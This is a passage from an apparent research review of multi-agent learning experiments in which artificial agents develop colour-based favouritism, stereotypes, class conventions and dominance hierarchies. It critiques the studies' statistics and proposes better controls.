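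The researchers then froze the networks and placed each fish between a shoal of its own colour and one of the other colour. Most fish spent almost all their time near their own colour. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, so the fish had no built-in attraction to their own colour.

Since neither group had seen the other colour, this design matches the 8:0 condition. Curiosity should draw a fish towards a shoal it has never seen, but the network could no longer adapt after training. The fish probably kept following the kind of image they had learned to follow, so their choice doesn't show that they recognised both shoals as fish and preferred one.

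The artificial fish were modelled on real zebrafish from an earlier study described by McGraw and colleagues. Those zebrafish grew up among fish of one of two colourings and spent about 62% of their time near the familiar colouring, whatever their own was. An experiment with the red and blue agents could easily separate familiar colour from own colour in the same way. If a red agent raised among blue ones chose blue partners, familiarity would explain the choice. If it chose red partners, resemblance to itself might matter, since an agent in this game can see its own body.

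### Telling individuals apart

In the basic game, all agents of one colour look the same. Köster and colleagues added a distinctive pixel to each agent so that others could learn to recognise it. They also made one agent of each colour a worse partner, because meeting it froze both agents for longer than the usual 16 steps. They varied the length of this freeze between runs. The mixed server used a ratio of 7:1.

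Each colour included one individual that caused a freeze. Agents learned to avoid both of these individuals when the freeze was long and neither when it was short. At intermediate lengths, they learned to avoid the one of their own colour more reliably than the one of the other colour. When a darker pixel made individuals harder to recognise, agents needed a longer freeze to learn to tell them apart.

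This difference could add to favouritism. Suppose a meeting with an ordinary agent is worth 10 points and a meeting with a costly agent is worth 2. A red agent that can't tell the eight blue agents apart expects (7 × 10 + 2)/8 = 9 points from any of them. If it can recognise the costly red agent, it expects 10 points from any other red agent. It will then prefer red partners, even though the two colours contain the same mixture of agents.

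Group bias was larger in runs where agents were much better at recognising the costly individual in their own colour than in the other. The correlation was 0.63 with the brighter pixel (P = 0.021, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.88) and 0.58 with the darker one (P = 0.038, roughly 0.04 to 0.86). The intervals are wide because each correlation is based on only 13 runs.

The correlations also don't establish that poor recognition causes the bias. The length of the freeze differed between runs and could have affected both recognition and bias. Too little contact with the other colour could also cause both poor recognition and bias. Many runs with the same freeze length would rule out the first explanation. To test the second, an experimenter could keep contact constant and make only the other colour's distinctive pixels brighter. If the bias fell, better recognition would be a likely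 cause.

### Counting meetings among live agents

Köster and colleagues also counted who met whom during training. In five runs with a 6:2 split, agents met partners of their own colour more often, relative to mixed meetings, than chance would predict. This held for both majority agents (t(4) = 13.7, P < 0.001) and minority agents (t(4) = 12.1, P < 0.001).

Eight agents can form 28 pairs. If six agents are one colour and two are the other, 12 of those pairs are mixed. The table compares the shares that random pairing would produce with those the researchers used as the chance level.

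| Type of pair | Possible pairs | Share under random pairing | Published chance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 15 | 54% | 30/44, or 68% |
| Both in the minority | 1 | 4% | 2/44, or 5% |
| Mixed | 12 | 43% | 12/44, or 27% |

The published figures of 30 and 2 count each same-colour pair twice, once from each agent's side, but the figure of 12 counts each mixed pair once. These figures are correct if the researchers tallied the meetings in the same uneven way. If they counted every meeting equally, the published shares understate the favouritism, because random agents would score 0.79 for same-colour meetings and 1.57 for mixed ones instead of 1 for both. Correcting the shares would then double the ratio of same-colour to mixed scores.

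The conclusion that agents favoured their own colour therefore holds either way, and the two-choice probe doesn't use these shares. The size of the effect also matters for a replication, so an experimenter should check the data and figure code in Google DeepMind's *tabula_rasa_agents* (2024) before comparing new results with the published chart.

Another weakness of counting meetings is that a meeting depends on two agents. Köster and colleagues trained some agents only on a 4:4 server, where each agent plays with three others of its own colour and four of the other colour. They then placed two red and two blue of these agents with four agents from the biased 6:2 population. The agents trained with nearly equal contact now had more meetings with their own colour, although none of the eight agents learned during the test.

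A red agent with no preference can end up mostly with red partners because biased red agents seek it out and biased blue agents don't. Logging which agent fired the beam would help show whose choice produced each meeting. If the newcomers had kept learning, their skewed contact could have given them the bias too, which could be tested by leaving learning switched on.

### Agents or training runs as data points

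The F statistics for the probe treat each agent, rather than each independent training run, as a data point. For each ratio, the researchers tested six red and six blue agents from a single population. The five ratios gave 60 data points, and subtracting one for each of the ten group averages (two colours at five ratios) leaves the 50 degrees of freedom in F(4,50).

Agents that train together influence one another, so their scores can be correlated. For example, if the red agents in one run happen to avoid blue ones early on, every blue agent in that run loses experience with red. When the scores of m agents from one population have a correlation of ρ, they give as much information about the average as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent agents. With 12 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two independent agents.

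The very large F values therefore mean that the populations differed from each other far more than agents within the same population did, but they don't measure how much two populations trained at the same ratio would differ. The comparisons of meetings during training are sounder in this respect. Their four degrees of freedom fit a paired comparison of five runs, although the researchers describe a two-sample test on ten values, which would have eight.

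Köster and colleagues trained four more populations at 6:2 and analysed all five with a model that groups agents by run. This tests whether the bias at 6:2 depends on one random seed, but it doesn't estimate how much results vary between runs at 8:0 or 4:4.

The effect of contact has some support even if each population counts as one observation. If the ratio had no influence, five populations would line up in the predicted order, from most to least biased, one time in 120. The researchers also repeated the series with other colours and with a single resource, so the evidence doesn't depend on five populations alone. But each repetition also changed something else, so none is an exact replication.

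A stronger test would train at least ten populations at each ratio and use each population's average bias as one data point. Ten per ratio would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between two ratios.

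## Testing for favouritism when labels predict behaviour

In the experiments on unequal contact, a partner's colour did not predict how rewarding the partner was to meet. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, tested whether agents learn statistical discrimination from reward alone when partners of one colour do behave worse.

A bias of this kind needs a link between label and behaviour. Published experiments differ mainly in how much of that link the experimenters supplied.

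### The boat race

Six agents stand on a river bank beside three boats, and most of the apples that give them reward are on the far side. Each boat needs two rowers. Before each race, the agents have 65 steps to walk around and pair up. Once two agents are behind a boat's barrier, no other agent can get in. The agents then have 230 steps to cross the river. An episode has two or eight races.

An agent in a boat can paddle or flail. If both rowers paddle, the boat moves one square every three steps. Flailing moves the boat only 10% of the time, and a paddling partner loses half a point. The game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating earns the most if the partner also cooperates and the least if the partner does not. When three of the other five players always paddled, a sixth player earned about 800 points by paddling and about 490 by flailing, but flailing earned more when paddlers were rare.

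Every agent is either purple or teal and wears a badge, a small pattern of pixels that changes from one episode to the next. Colour is easier to see, but only the badge identifies an individual.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first calculated the value of careful partner choice. R and S are again the payoffs for cooperating with a cooperator and with a defector, k is the number of races, and ρ is the probability that a partner chosen by colour cooperates. The table gives the payoffs for R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5.

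| Strategy | Total payoff | Two races | Eight races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour and always cooperate | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3 | 12 |
| Choose by colour, but leave a partner that defects | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)(R − S) | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose by colour once, then only agents seen cooperating | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Always know who cooperates | kR | 6 | 24 |

The 3.75 in the second row is an average of two cases. Half the time, the first partner cooperates, the pair stays together and the agent earns 6. The rest of the time, the agent earns nothing in the first race and an average of 1.5 with a new partner in the second.

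An agent gains less from watching individuals as colour becomes more reliable. With ρ = 0.8, choosing by colour alone earns 4.8 over two races and watching everyone earns 5.4, a difference of 0.6, compared with 1.5 when ρ = 0.5.

### A society with a bias built in

The experimenters created the biased society themselves. They trained each bot to either paddle or flail, with a bonus of 5 points for each stroke of its assigned type and a penalty of 5 for each stroke of the other, and then stopped its learning. The bots almost always used their assigned stroke, and those trained to paddle never flailed in 350 episodes.

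Each training community had 20 bots: n purple paddlers, n teal flailers, 10 − n purple flailers and 10 − n teal paddlers. If n is 8, 80% of purple bots paddle but only 20% of teal ones do. If n is 5, half the bots of each colour paddle, so colour doesn't predict behaviour. Every community had ten bots of each colour and ten paddlers in total, so the communities differed only in how well colour predicted behaviour.

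One new learner trained in each community, playing with five bots at a time. The researchers used two learning algorithms, each with and without a memory module that lets a network carry information from one step to the next. They then tested each learner for 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour, so a learner that still chose by colour must have learned to do so during training.

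Their measure is the discrimination index:

D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

Here P_pc is the number of times the learner shared a boat with a purple cooperator, P_td is the number of times it shared one with a teal defector, and so on. The first two terms measure how much the learner's choices depend on colour, and the last two how much they depend on behaviour.

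Suppose a learner rides with purple cooperators 20 times, purple defectors 18 times, teal cooperators 7 times and teal defectors 5 times. Then D = 13 + 13 − 2 − 2 = 22. If it had ridden 18 times with teal cooperators and 7 times with purple defectors instead, D would be −22. In simulations, D was usually between −10 and 10 for an agent that chose at random, and it was between 28 and 48 for one that always chose a particular colour when it could.

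The index doesn't measure in-group favouritism, because a purple learner that always chose teal partners would score as high as one that always chose purple partners. It can also miss discrimination. A learner that rode only with purple cooperators would score 0, because it would be selecting by colour and behaviour equally. An experimenter should therefore publish all four counts and compute the label-swap score F for learners of each colour.

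### What the learners picked up

All learners from strongly biased communities chose partners by colour in the test, and some did so nearly as much as possible. The table shows average scores.

| Memory | Races per episode | D in the first race | D in the last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only learners with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first. Learners that trained with eight races discriminated less than those that trained with two, which fits the payoff calculation.

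The two lowest averages fall within the range expected from random choice, but that range is for a single learner, and averages over many learners vary less. Better evidence is that, across communities, the index rose roughly in a straight line as colour became a better predictor. Each learner trained alone among frozen bots, so the learners could not influence one another as the red and blue agents of Köster and colleagues could. But each combination of settings had only one learner of each colour, so the study doesn't show how much two learners with identical training would differ.

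Surprisingly, the learners' preference for one colour increased linearly with how well colour predicted behaviour. If 60% of purple bots and 40% of teal bots paddle, a learner that can see only colour should choose purple every time, just as it should when the figures are 90% and 10%. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the learners were hedging, since any five bots drawn from a community may not reflect its overall pattern.

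The reason the learners largely ignored behaviour is less clear. Even those with memory and eight races came closest to the simplest strategy in the payoff table. A useful colour might have removed the incentive to watch individuals, or watching them might have been too hard for these networks. Learners from communities where colour was useless scored only slightly below 0 in the last race, so they barely chose by behaviour either. This suggests that difficulty was at least part of the reason.

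The experiment shows that a learner can absorb a bias from a biased society without reading anything. It can't show how such a society arises, because the experimenters decided which bots would paddle. The bots were also frozen, so a teal paddler that nobody chose would go on paddling. People who face discrimination, by contrast, can change their behaviour in response, which may make the label a better predictor.

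### A market that guesses what agents will sell

Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) adapted the AI Economist's world of wood, stone and houses for *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations in deep multiagent reinforcement learning*. They trained both the agents and a separate "market decider", which learned to guess what each agent was about to sell. All the networks started with random weights.

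An agent can sell two units of wood or stone for one point, but only if the market correctly guesses which material is being sold. The market gains a point for a successful trade and loses one for a wrong guess. It receives a 16-digit code that identifies the agent. Choppers succeed in 75% of attempts to gather wood and 25% of attempts to gather stone, while miners have the reverse success rates. A third type specialises in building houses.

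In the first study, the codes were random, so the market could succeed only by learning about each agent separately. Its guesses eventually matched the agents' skills 95% of the time, though learning took longer with larger populations. This baseline shows that the network had enough capacity to treat each agent as an individual.

In the second study, three digits of the code served as a group label. Half of each group shared a specialism and the other half was split equally between the other two specialisms, so a group known for chopping had two choppers for every miner. The rest of the code still identified each agent, but agents in the market learned the group pattern first and began to expect wood from the whole group, including its miners.

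A rough calculation shows why a miner would give in. The miner needs about 2.7 steps to gather two units of stone and 8 to gather two of wood. The calculation ignores house-building and assumes that a failed sale wastes only one step.

| How often the market expects stone | Steps per point from selling stone | Steps per point from selling wood |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
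| 10% | 12.7 | 9.1 |

Once the market predicts stone less than about 15% of the time, the miner earns more by selling wood, even though it is bad at gathering it. Each sale of wood then confirms the market's prediction, so the market has no errors to learn from.

Accordingly, compared with agents in the first study, those whose skill was in the minority within their group gathered the material they were good at about 21 percentage points less often and offered it for sale 11 percentage points less often. Agents with the majority skill specialised slightly more and earned 1.36 more points of reward on average, while the minority earned 3.62 fewer. The group's total reward hardly changed, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would have missed the harm to the minority.

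With 30 agents, the market still judged most minority agents by their own skills, but with 600 it judged them almost entirely by their group. Learning about 600 individuals takes much longer than learning about 30, while the group pattern is just as easy to learn in either population, so agents in a large population have more time to conform to it.

The reported test for population size has nearly 8,000 degrees of freedom, although there were only four sizes. It probably counts successive stages of the same training run as separate observations, which raises the same problem as in the contact experiments.

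### A convention that outlives its founders

In the third study, Gelpí and colleagues removed the original reason for the stereotype by replacing the trained agents, 20% at a time, with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their group. After five rounds, all the original agents were gone and every group had as many choppers as miners.

The stereotype grew stronger between the first replacement and the last, as the gap in behaviour between agents that fitted their group's reputation and agents that didn't widened by at least 21 percentage points. When new miners joined a "chopper" group, other agents already expected wood from them, and they mostly learned to gather wood. Total reward fell below its level in the second study because more agents were doing work they were bad at.

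The researchers then replaced the market with an untrained one. It had no data from a group with a real difference in skills, but it learned the same stereotype from the agents' behaviour.

The convention survived because the old and new learners overlapped. The new market learned it from experienced agents, who had learned it from the old market. Replacing the market and every agent at once would be a useful control, because nothing would be left to carry the convention. If the stereotype still came back in the same direction, something in the environment must favour it.

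The experimenters supplied the original two-to-one ratio but not the behaviour that later kept the stereotype going. The ratio seems to have been necessary here, because in their first study, where codes and skills were unrelated from the start, the market learned about individuals instead. The stereotype also differs from in-group favouritism, because the market belongs to no group and the agents don't choose partners by label.

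### People in the same task

Gelpí and colleagues recruited 447 adults for the fourth study and assigned each to play either an agent or the market. The other side's behaviour came from one recorded run of the third study.

Everyone who played an agent had a skill that didn't match their group's reputation. When the market expected a material they weren't good at, their odds of offering the one they were good at were about a tenth as high as otherwise, and they offered it less often as the game went on.

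Players in the market saw coloured aliens with individual name tags and guessed what each would bring. They increasingly relied on colour, and they came to believe in the stereotype. When all the original agents had been replaced, players overestimated how many members of a group shared its supposed skill by 19 percentage points. About 41% judged the aliens' world to be fair, and 13% judged it somewhat unfair. Scores on questionnaires about defending the social system or favouring hierarchy did not meaningfully predict how much people stereotyped.

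Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence for a shared mechanism. The market players made 150 guesses about a population of 300 aliens, so on average they met each alien less than once. They had little chance to learn about individuals and had to use colour, whereas agents in the artificial market had time to learn about both. The recordings also could not respond to the players, so the experiment tests each half of the feedback loop separately and doesn't show people creating or maintaining a stereotype together.

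### How a meaningless label gains meaning

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) begins with labels that predict nothing. Pairs of agents divide a pie, and each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands total 100% or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The agents are "dark" or "light" and otherwise identical. Each one remembers what recent partners of each colour demanded, expects the next partner of that colour to behave similarly, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead.

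Suppose a light agent remembers ten dark partners, of which five demanded 70%, three demanded 50% and two demanded 30%. A dark agent remembers ten light partners, of which two demanded 70%, two demanded 50% and six demanded 30%.

| Demand | When it succeeds | Expected share, light agent | Expected share, dark agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Always | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | Partner demands 30% or 50% | 25 | 40 |
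| 70% | Partner demands 30% | 14 | 42 |

The light agent should demand 30% and the dark agent 70%. When they meet, each gets what it asked for and adds another memory that supports the same choice next time. If all the agents form memories like these, no agent can gain by changing only its own demand. The colours, which started out meaningless, now predict behaviour.

Whether this happens and which colour benefits depend on chance. If an agent's past partners made the three demands equally often, asking for 50% has the highest expected payoff, at 33, so a population moves away from equal shares only with some luck.

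In one run with 50 agents of each colour, Axtell and colleagues found nearly equal sharing after 150 periods. After 225 periods of another run, dark agents were taking 70% from light agents, while agents of the same colour shared equally. By the end of a third run, dark agents shared equally with one another and dominated the light agents, who fought among themselves.

Equal sharing is the most stable arrangement in the very long run, provided that agents have long memories and rarely make random demands. But it can take an extremely long time to reach. Even with only ten agents of each colour, agents escaped a class system too rarely for the researchers to measure how long it took.

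These agents calculate the best reply from a fixed rule, so they are not from-scratch agents in the strict sense. The modellers also made them keep a separate memory for each colour. *The emergence of discrimination due to miscategorization* (Yasar, 2024) similarly supplies the categories. Its agents decide whether to fight over a prize, and some of them keep separate records for two types of an irrelevant trait. One type becomes a more frequent target than the other, mainly when fighting carries only a small penalty. Without these separate records, no agent could single out one type.

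Agents that learn from reward can also build conventions around a label. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020), in *The emergence of segregation*, simulated 500 simple reinforcement learners with fixed markers. Two agents each earned 1.5 points if they chose the same action and 1 point if they didn't. An agent became more likely to repeat an action if the reward exceeded the agent's aspiration level, and less likely if the reward fell below it.

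With aspirations between 1 and 1.25, agents with the same marker settled on a shared action for meeting each other, and the whole population settled on one action for meetings between agents with different markers. With lower aspirations, every result met the agents' aspirations, so they kept repeating their first action. With higher aspirations, they kept switching actions. When one action gave a higher reward than the other, all the agents learned it and ignored the markers.

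That last result may help explain why random codes produced no stereotypes in the market experiment. A miner earns more by selling stone, so its skill favours one convention over the other. In the pie game, nothing about the agents favours either colour, so chance can have more influence.

### When the smaller group learns faster

Group size can put a minority at a disadvantage. Bruner identified this effect in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, and O'Connor (2017) tested it in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, using simulations based on the model of Axtell and colleagues.

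This happens because minority agents learn about the other group faster. In a population of 18 majority agents and 2 minority agents that meet at random, 95% of a minority agent's meetings are with the majority, but only 11% of a majority agent's meetings are with the minority. If each agent remembers its last ten partners from the other group, a minority agent fills that memory in about 11 meetings and a majority agent in about 95. The minority therefore adapts to the majority's early behaviour long before the majority adapts to the minority's.

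Learning quickly puts agents at a disadvantage if they first learn to demand little. The table shows how much each demand earns on average from a pie of 10 while partners still choose at random, and which group O'Connor found more likely to end up with the larger share.

| Low and high demands | Low earns | Medium (5) earns | High earns | Group more likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Majority |
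| 3 and 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2 and 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority, by less |
| 1 and 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Minority, by less |

In the top row, the minority quickly learns to demand 4. Majority agents then learn to demand 6 because their minority partners accept 4. In the bottom two rows, a high demand earns more than a low one at first, so the minority benefits from learning quickly. The advantage is smaller because most of these populations settle on equal shares.

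Caution can turn the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. O'Connor also made each extra unit satisfy agents less than the last, using the formula 3 ln(x + 1). With demands of 2 and 8, the low demand is then worth 3.3 at the start and the high demand 2.2, and the majority becomes more likely to gain.

Initial hostility has a similar effect. In another version, agents that had never met the other group were more likely to open with a high demand. When the majority made up 90% of the population and the demands were 3, 5 and 7, the majority took the larger portion in about 85% of runs, up from 20% without this hostility. Both groups were equally hostile, but the minority learned to give way first, so mild favouritism on both sides can produce inequality that benefits the majority.

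In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) looked for the effect in people. In each of 14 sessions, a majority of six players faced a minority of two over 100 rounds, and each player could demand only 4 or 6. The players didn't know there were groups. Both minority players took part in every round, while each majority player took part in about a third.

The groups behaved almost identically in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20, minority players made the low demand 69% of the time and majority players 50%. The p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive because the sample was small. The result supports the explanation based on learning speed. However, the players didn't know about the groups, so they couldn't discriminate by label. They also couldn't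 demand equal shares, so every bargain that divided the whole pie was unequal.

### Varying the link between label and behaviour

A from-scratch control should test separately whether learners can absorb, maintain and create a link between label and behaviour.

| Condition | Link at the start | What a lasting bias would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | The experimenter sets it and keeps it | Learners absorb a bias from their surroundings |
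| Temporary difference | The experimenter sets it, then removes it | The population maintains a bias that has lost its basis |
| No difference | None | Learning and chance can give a label meaning |

The "no difference" condition needs deep learners with separate networks, playing a game such as dividing a pie, which has several equally good conventions. The label should be one visible feature among many, so that the agents have to discover that it is useful. The groups should be the same size, because otherwise a difference in learning speed could look like an effect of the label. Unequal sizes should be tested as a further condition.

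If purple agents dominate in half the runs and teal agents in the other half, the difference averaged across seeds is zero even though every run produced a class system. Yasar avoids this by averaging the absolute size of the difference. But that average is above zero even without a class system, because two groups rarely score exactly the same. The experimenter should therefore compare it with a chance level found by shuffling the labels, as with clustering on a map.

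## Testing for groups and ranks that nobody labelled

Agents that can tell one another apart can form groups and ranks without colour labels. Two agents may help each other and nobody else, several may keep attacking the same victim, or a whole population may settle into a ranking in which some always give way to others. A label swap can't detect these patterns because there is no label to swap, so the experimenter has to look for them in the record of who did what to whom.

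### Finding groups in the record

The record consists of two tables, one for counts of help and the other for counts of attacks. Each has a row for each agent that acts and a column for each agent it acts on.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts language-model agents as factional only if they direct more positive interaction towards peers with their own label and the network of interactions splits into communities that match the labels. Without labels, the experimenter has to find the communities first and then test whether their members favour one another, which can become circular if both steps use the same data. For example, six agents can split into two trios in ten ways. If they help at random, 40% of the help stays inside the trios on average, but the split with the highest share will usually exceed 40% by chance. The experimenter can avoid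 this problem by finding the groups in one half of the episodes and testing for favouritism in the other half.

The chance level also has to account for group size. *SCoUT* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to communicate within learned groups, compares the share of messages that stay inside a group with 1/M, where M is the number of groups. This is accurate only for large groups of equal size. With two groups, 1/M is 50%, but the chance level is 40% for two groups of three agents and 68% for groups of 80 and 20.

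A shuffled network gives a better baseline. The experimenter keeps the total help each agent gave and received but randomly reassigns who helped whom, and repeats this many times. Keeping the totals prevents one generous or popular agent from looking like the centre of an alliance. Agents with neighbouring territory may fight often just because they are close, so their starting positions should change between episodes.

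| Pattern | Measure | Chance comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable alliance | Share of help inside groups found in other episodes, and how long partnerships last | Shuffled network with the same totals |
| Repeated exclusion | Largest share of attacks or deaths that falls on one agent | The same number of attacks or deaths spread at random |
| Settled ranks | How consistently one agent in each pair gives way, and whether the pairs form a single order | A separate coin toss for each pair |

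The same tables work for language-model agents. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) observed in-group bias in trust over 500 turns when group labels were visible. Without visible labels, any groups would have to be based mainly on individual history.

### A pecking order among equal learners

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents form random pairs and play one round. An agent sees only its opponent's number before it chooses "hawk" or "dove".

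| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Agent plays hawk** | 5 | −10 |

If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, hawk earns 5 − 15p on average and dove earns −2p, so hawk is better only when p is below 5/13, or about 38%. If two untrained agents each start by playing hawk half the time, both learn to play it less. Once one of them falls below 38%, the other does better by playing hawk, which pushes the first further towards dove, so a small difference in luck can decide which agent dominates.

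Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their rounds in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness is more than 0.55 higher than the other's. Each agent had its own network and received no reward for rank itself.

The researchers trained 300 populations, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. Of these, 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were straight lines, in which each agent dominated everyone below it. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible outcomes, of which 720 are straight lines. If a coin toss decided each pair, a straight line would appear about 2% of the time.

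Which agent came top seems to have been arbitrary. If the 300 populations had each ended up with one of the 720 possible linear hierarchies at random, there would have been about 245 different hierarchies, close to the number the researchers found.

The payoffs explain why one agent in each pair gives way, but not why the pairs form a single ranking. This probably happens because each network generalises, so an agent that has succeeded with hawk against one opponent becomes more likely to try it against the next. Biologists describe similar "winner effects" and "loser effects" in animals. An experimenter could test this explanation by replacing the networks with tables that have a separate entry for each opponent. If single rankings then became rare, generalisation would be the likely cause.

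Ranks also depended on agents recognising their opponents. In further runs, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. Differences in aggressiveness within pairs were larger when agents saw the true number more often.

These ranks are a form of inequality. If dominant agents always play hawk and subordinates always play dove, the top agent in a line earns 5 points per round and the bottom agent loses 2, even though both started with the same abilities. Some averages are negative, so the Gini coefficient is a poor measure here.

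The comparison with animals is less informative. Rachum and colleagues found that the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle, both among their agents and among mice. But they chose the learning rate to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. The end ranks also have neighbours on only one side, so fewer cycles of adjacent ranks can include them. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another. An experimenter should therefore try several learning rates before deciding that ranks are settled.

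*When Small Differences Matter* (2026) simulated flocks in which every agent followed the same movement rules. When the agents were fully identical, they all had low influence, but slight differences in perception or movement were enough to create leaders. In Chicken Coop, agents can become different through learning.

### Teaching the order to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues then placed some trained agents among untrained newcomers, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. With two trained agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy in a median of 80% of pairs, although the newcomers had never met the agents they replaced.

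The trained agents still played hawk against newcomers whose numbers had belonged to agents they dominated, and dove against newcomers whose numbers had belonged to agents they obeyed. A newcomer with a high-ranking number therefore found that it gained points by playing hawk, while one with a low-ranking number lost 10 points whenever it tried hawk.

A rough calculation supports this account. Suppose the original order was a line and the trained agents came from random places in it. For any two newcomers, there is a 50% chance that at least one trained agent ranks between their numbers and so treats them differently. If those pairs always copy the old order and the other pairs are ordered by chance, the new order will match the old one for 75% of pairs on average. Swapping the newcomers' numbers would test this directly, since the ranks should follow the numbers.

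A number can thus keep its social meaning after the agent that earned it is gone, much as the group labels in the market experiment outlasted their original basis. If language-model agents keep their names between sessions, an experimenter testing whether ranks form from scratch should change all the names and clear the agents' memories.

### Groups from reciprocity and gossip

Testing for ranks requires only pairwise contests. In *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) asked what would make identical agents split into groups. In their model, every pair of agents starts with a "closeness" of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Closeness sets both the chance that the two interact and the chance that each cooperates when they do.

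The first rule is reciprocity. If both agents cooperate, the gap between their closeness and 1 shrinks by a factor of r. If both defect, their closeness shrinks by the same factor, and if only one defects, nothing changes. With r = 3, if both agents cooperate in their first interaction, their closeness rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the next time they interact, both cooperate with probability 0.69. If both defect instead, their closeness falls to 0.17 and they interact less often. When they do interact, both defect with probability 0.69.

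The second rule is transitivity. After two agents cooperate, they compare their closeness to every other agent, and in each case the one with the weaker opinion moves towards the other's view. For example, if one agent's closeness to a third agent is 0.62 and the other's is 0.10, the 0.62 drops to 0.31 when the transitivity factor is 2.

Agents earned an average of 0 without reciprocity, 0.24 with reciprocity alone, and 0.47 with both rules. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 1. With both rules, agents cooperated inside their groups and defected against outsiders. The clustering coefficient measures how often two partners of one agent are also partners of each other. In the basic model with 50 agents, it reached its maximum of 1 whenever both rules were active, at every strength the researchers tried.

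A clustering coefficient of 1 can indicate either a division into "us" and "them" or a single group containing everyone, so an experimenter should also report the number and sizes of the groups. Runs with identical settings could end in one large group, a couple of similar groups or mostly isolated agents. Extra trust produced one large group, and enough suspicion left every agent alone.

In-group bias also emerged without group markers in a simulated robot swarm (Miletitch and Raviv, 2026, *Emergent in-group bias*). The robots gathered resources and played a communication game. Each robot remembered its past interactions with particular partners, and these memories changed how likely it was to interact with them again. The bias persisted when the researchers varied memory, group size and the spread of resources.

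An earlier version of the model, *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication*, describes the rule more fully. Successful communication made two robots less aggressive towards each other and more likely to interact again. The robots were also divided among several nests. If robots from the same nest meet more often, the nests could also produce groups, as unequal contact did with the red and blue agents. Moving robots between nests at random would show how much of the bias depends on the nests.

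Both studies show that groups can form without labels or human text, but the researchers wrote the social rules, so neither study shows that agents would learn such rules from reward.

### Whether reward teaches agents to form teams

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tested this with agents that learn from reward. In one game, Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses a partner or nobody at every step. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 points each. If an agent chooses another that doesn't choose it back, it loses 2 points and the other gains 1.

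Selfish learners formed no teams and earned 0, probably because of how the payoffs were set. If another agent chooses back with probability p, an agent earns 4p − 2 on average by choosing it and p by waiting to be chosen. Choosing is better only when p is above 2/3. Among five agents that choose at random, p is at most 1/4, so an agent quickly learns to choose nobody.

Baker then changed the rewards during training. At the start of each episode, a random draw divided the agents into teams whose members shared part of their rewards. Each agent received only noisy information about who shared with whom, so it had to judge from behaviour whether another agent was a teammate. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the uncertainty. The agents now formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

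Oasis is a more complex game in which three agents compete for food that can support only two. They can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns after 100 steps. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among agents trained with random teams and uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had joined forces to keep it away from the food.

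The chance level for this measure is high when there are few deaths. If three deaths fall at random on three agents, the agent that dies most often suffers 63% of them on average, and if there is only one death, the figure is 100%. Agents trained with random teams died less often than selfish ones, which would raise the largest share even without an alliance. An experimenter should therefore calculate the chance level from the number of deaths in each episode.

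The reward design gave these agents long experience of being on teams, although they learned to form teams without human text and no one told them whom to exclude. Prisoner's Buddy teams were also more stable when training divided agents into separate teams than when it randomised all reward sharing. Baker's trained agents therefore belong in a separate condition, as do agents with a built-in dislike of inequality. The selfish learners are the stricter control, and they did not form alliances in these two games.

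These agents failed in Oasis because they had difficulty forming a team, not because the task was too hard. When Baker trained agents in fixed teams of two against one, the pair consistently controlled the food.

### Reputation and unequal groups

An agent's behaviour toward others can also depend on how they treated third parties. In another of Baker's tests, an agent watched two others play a Prisoner's Dilemma and then played one of them for the first time. Agents trained with uncertain reward sharing usually defected more often against a partner that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Selfish agents never learned to make this distinction.

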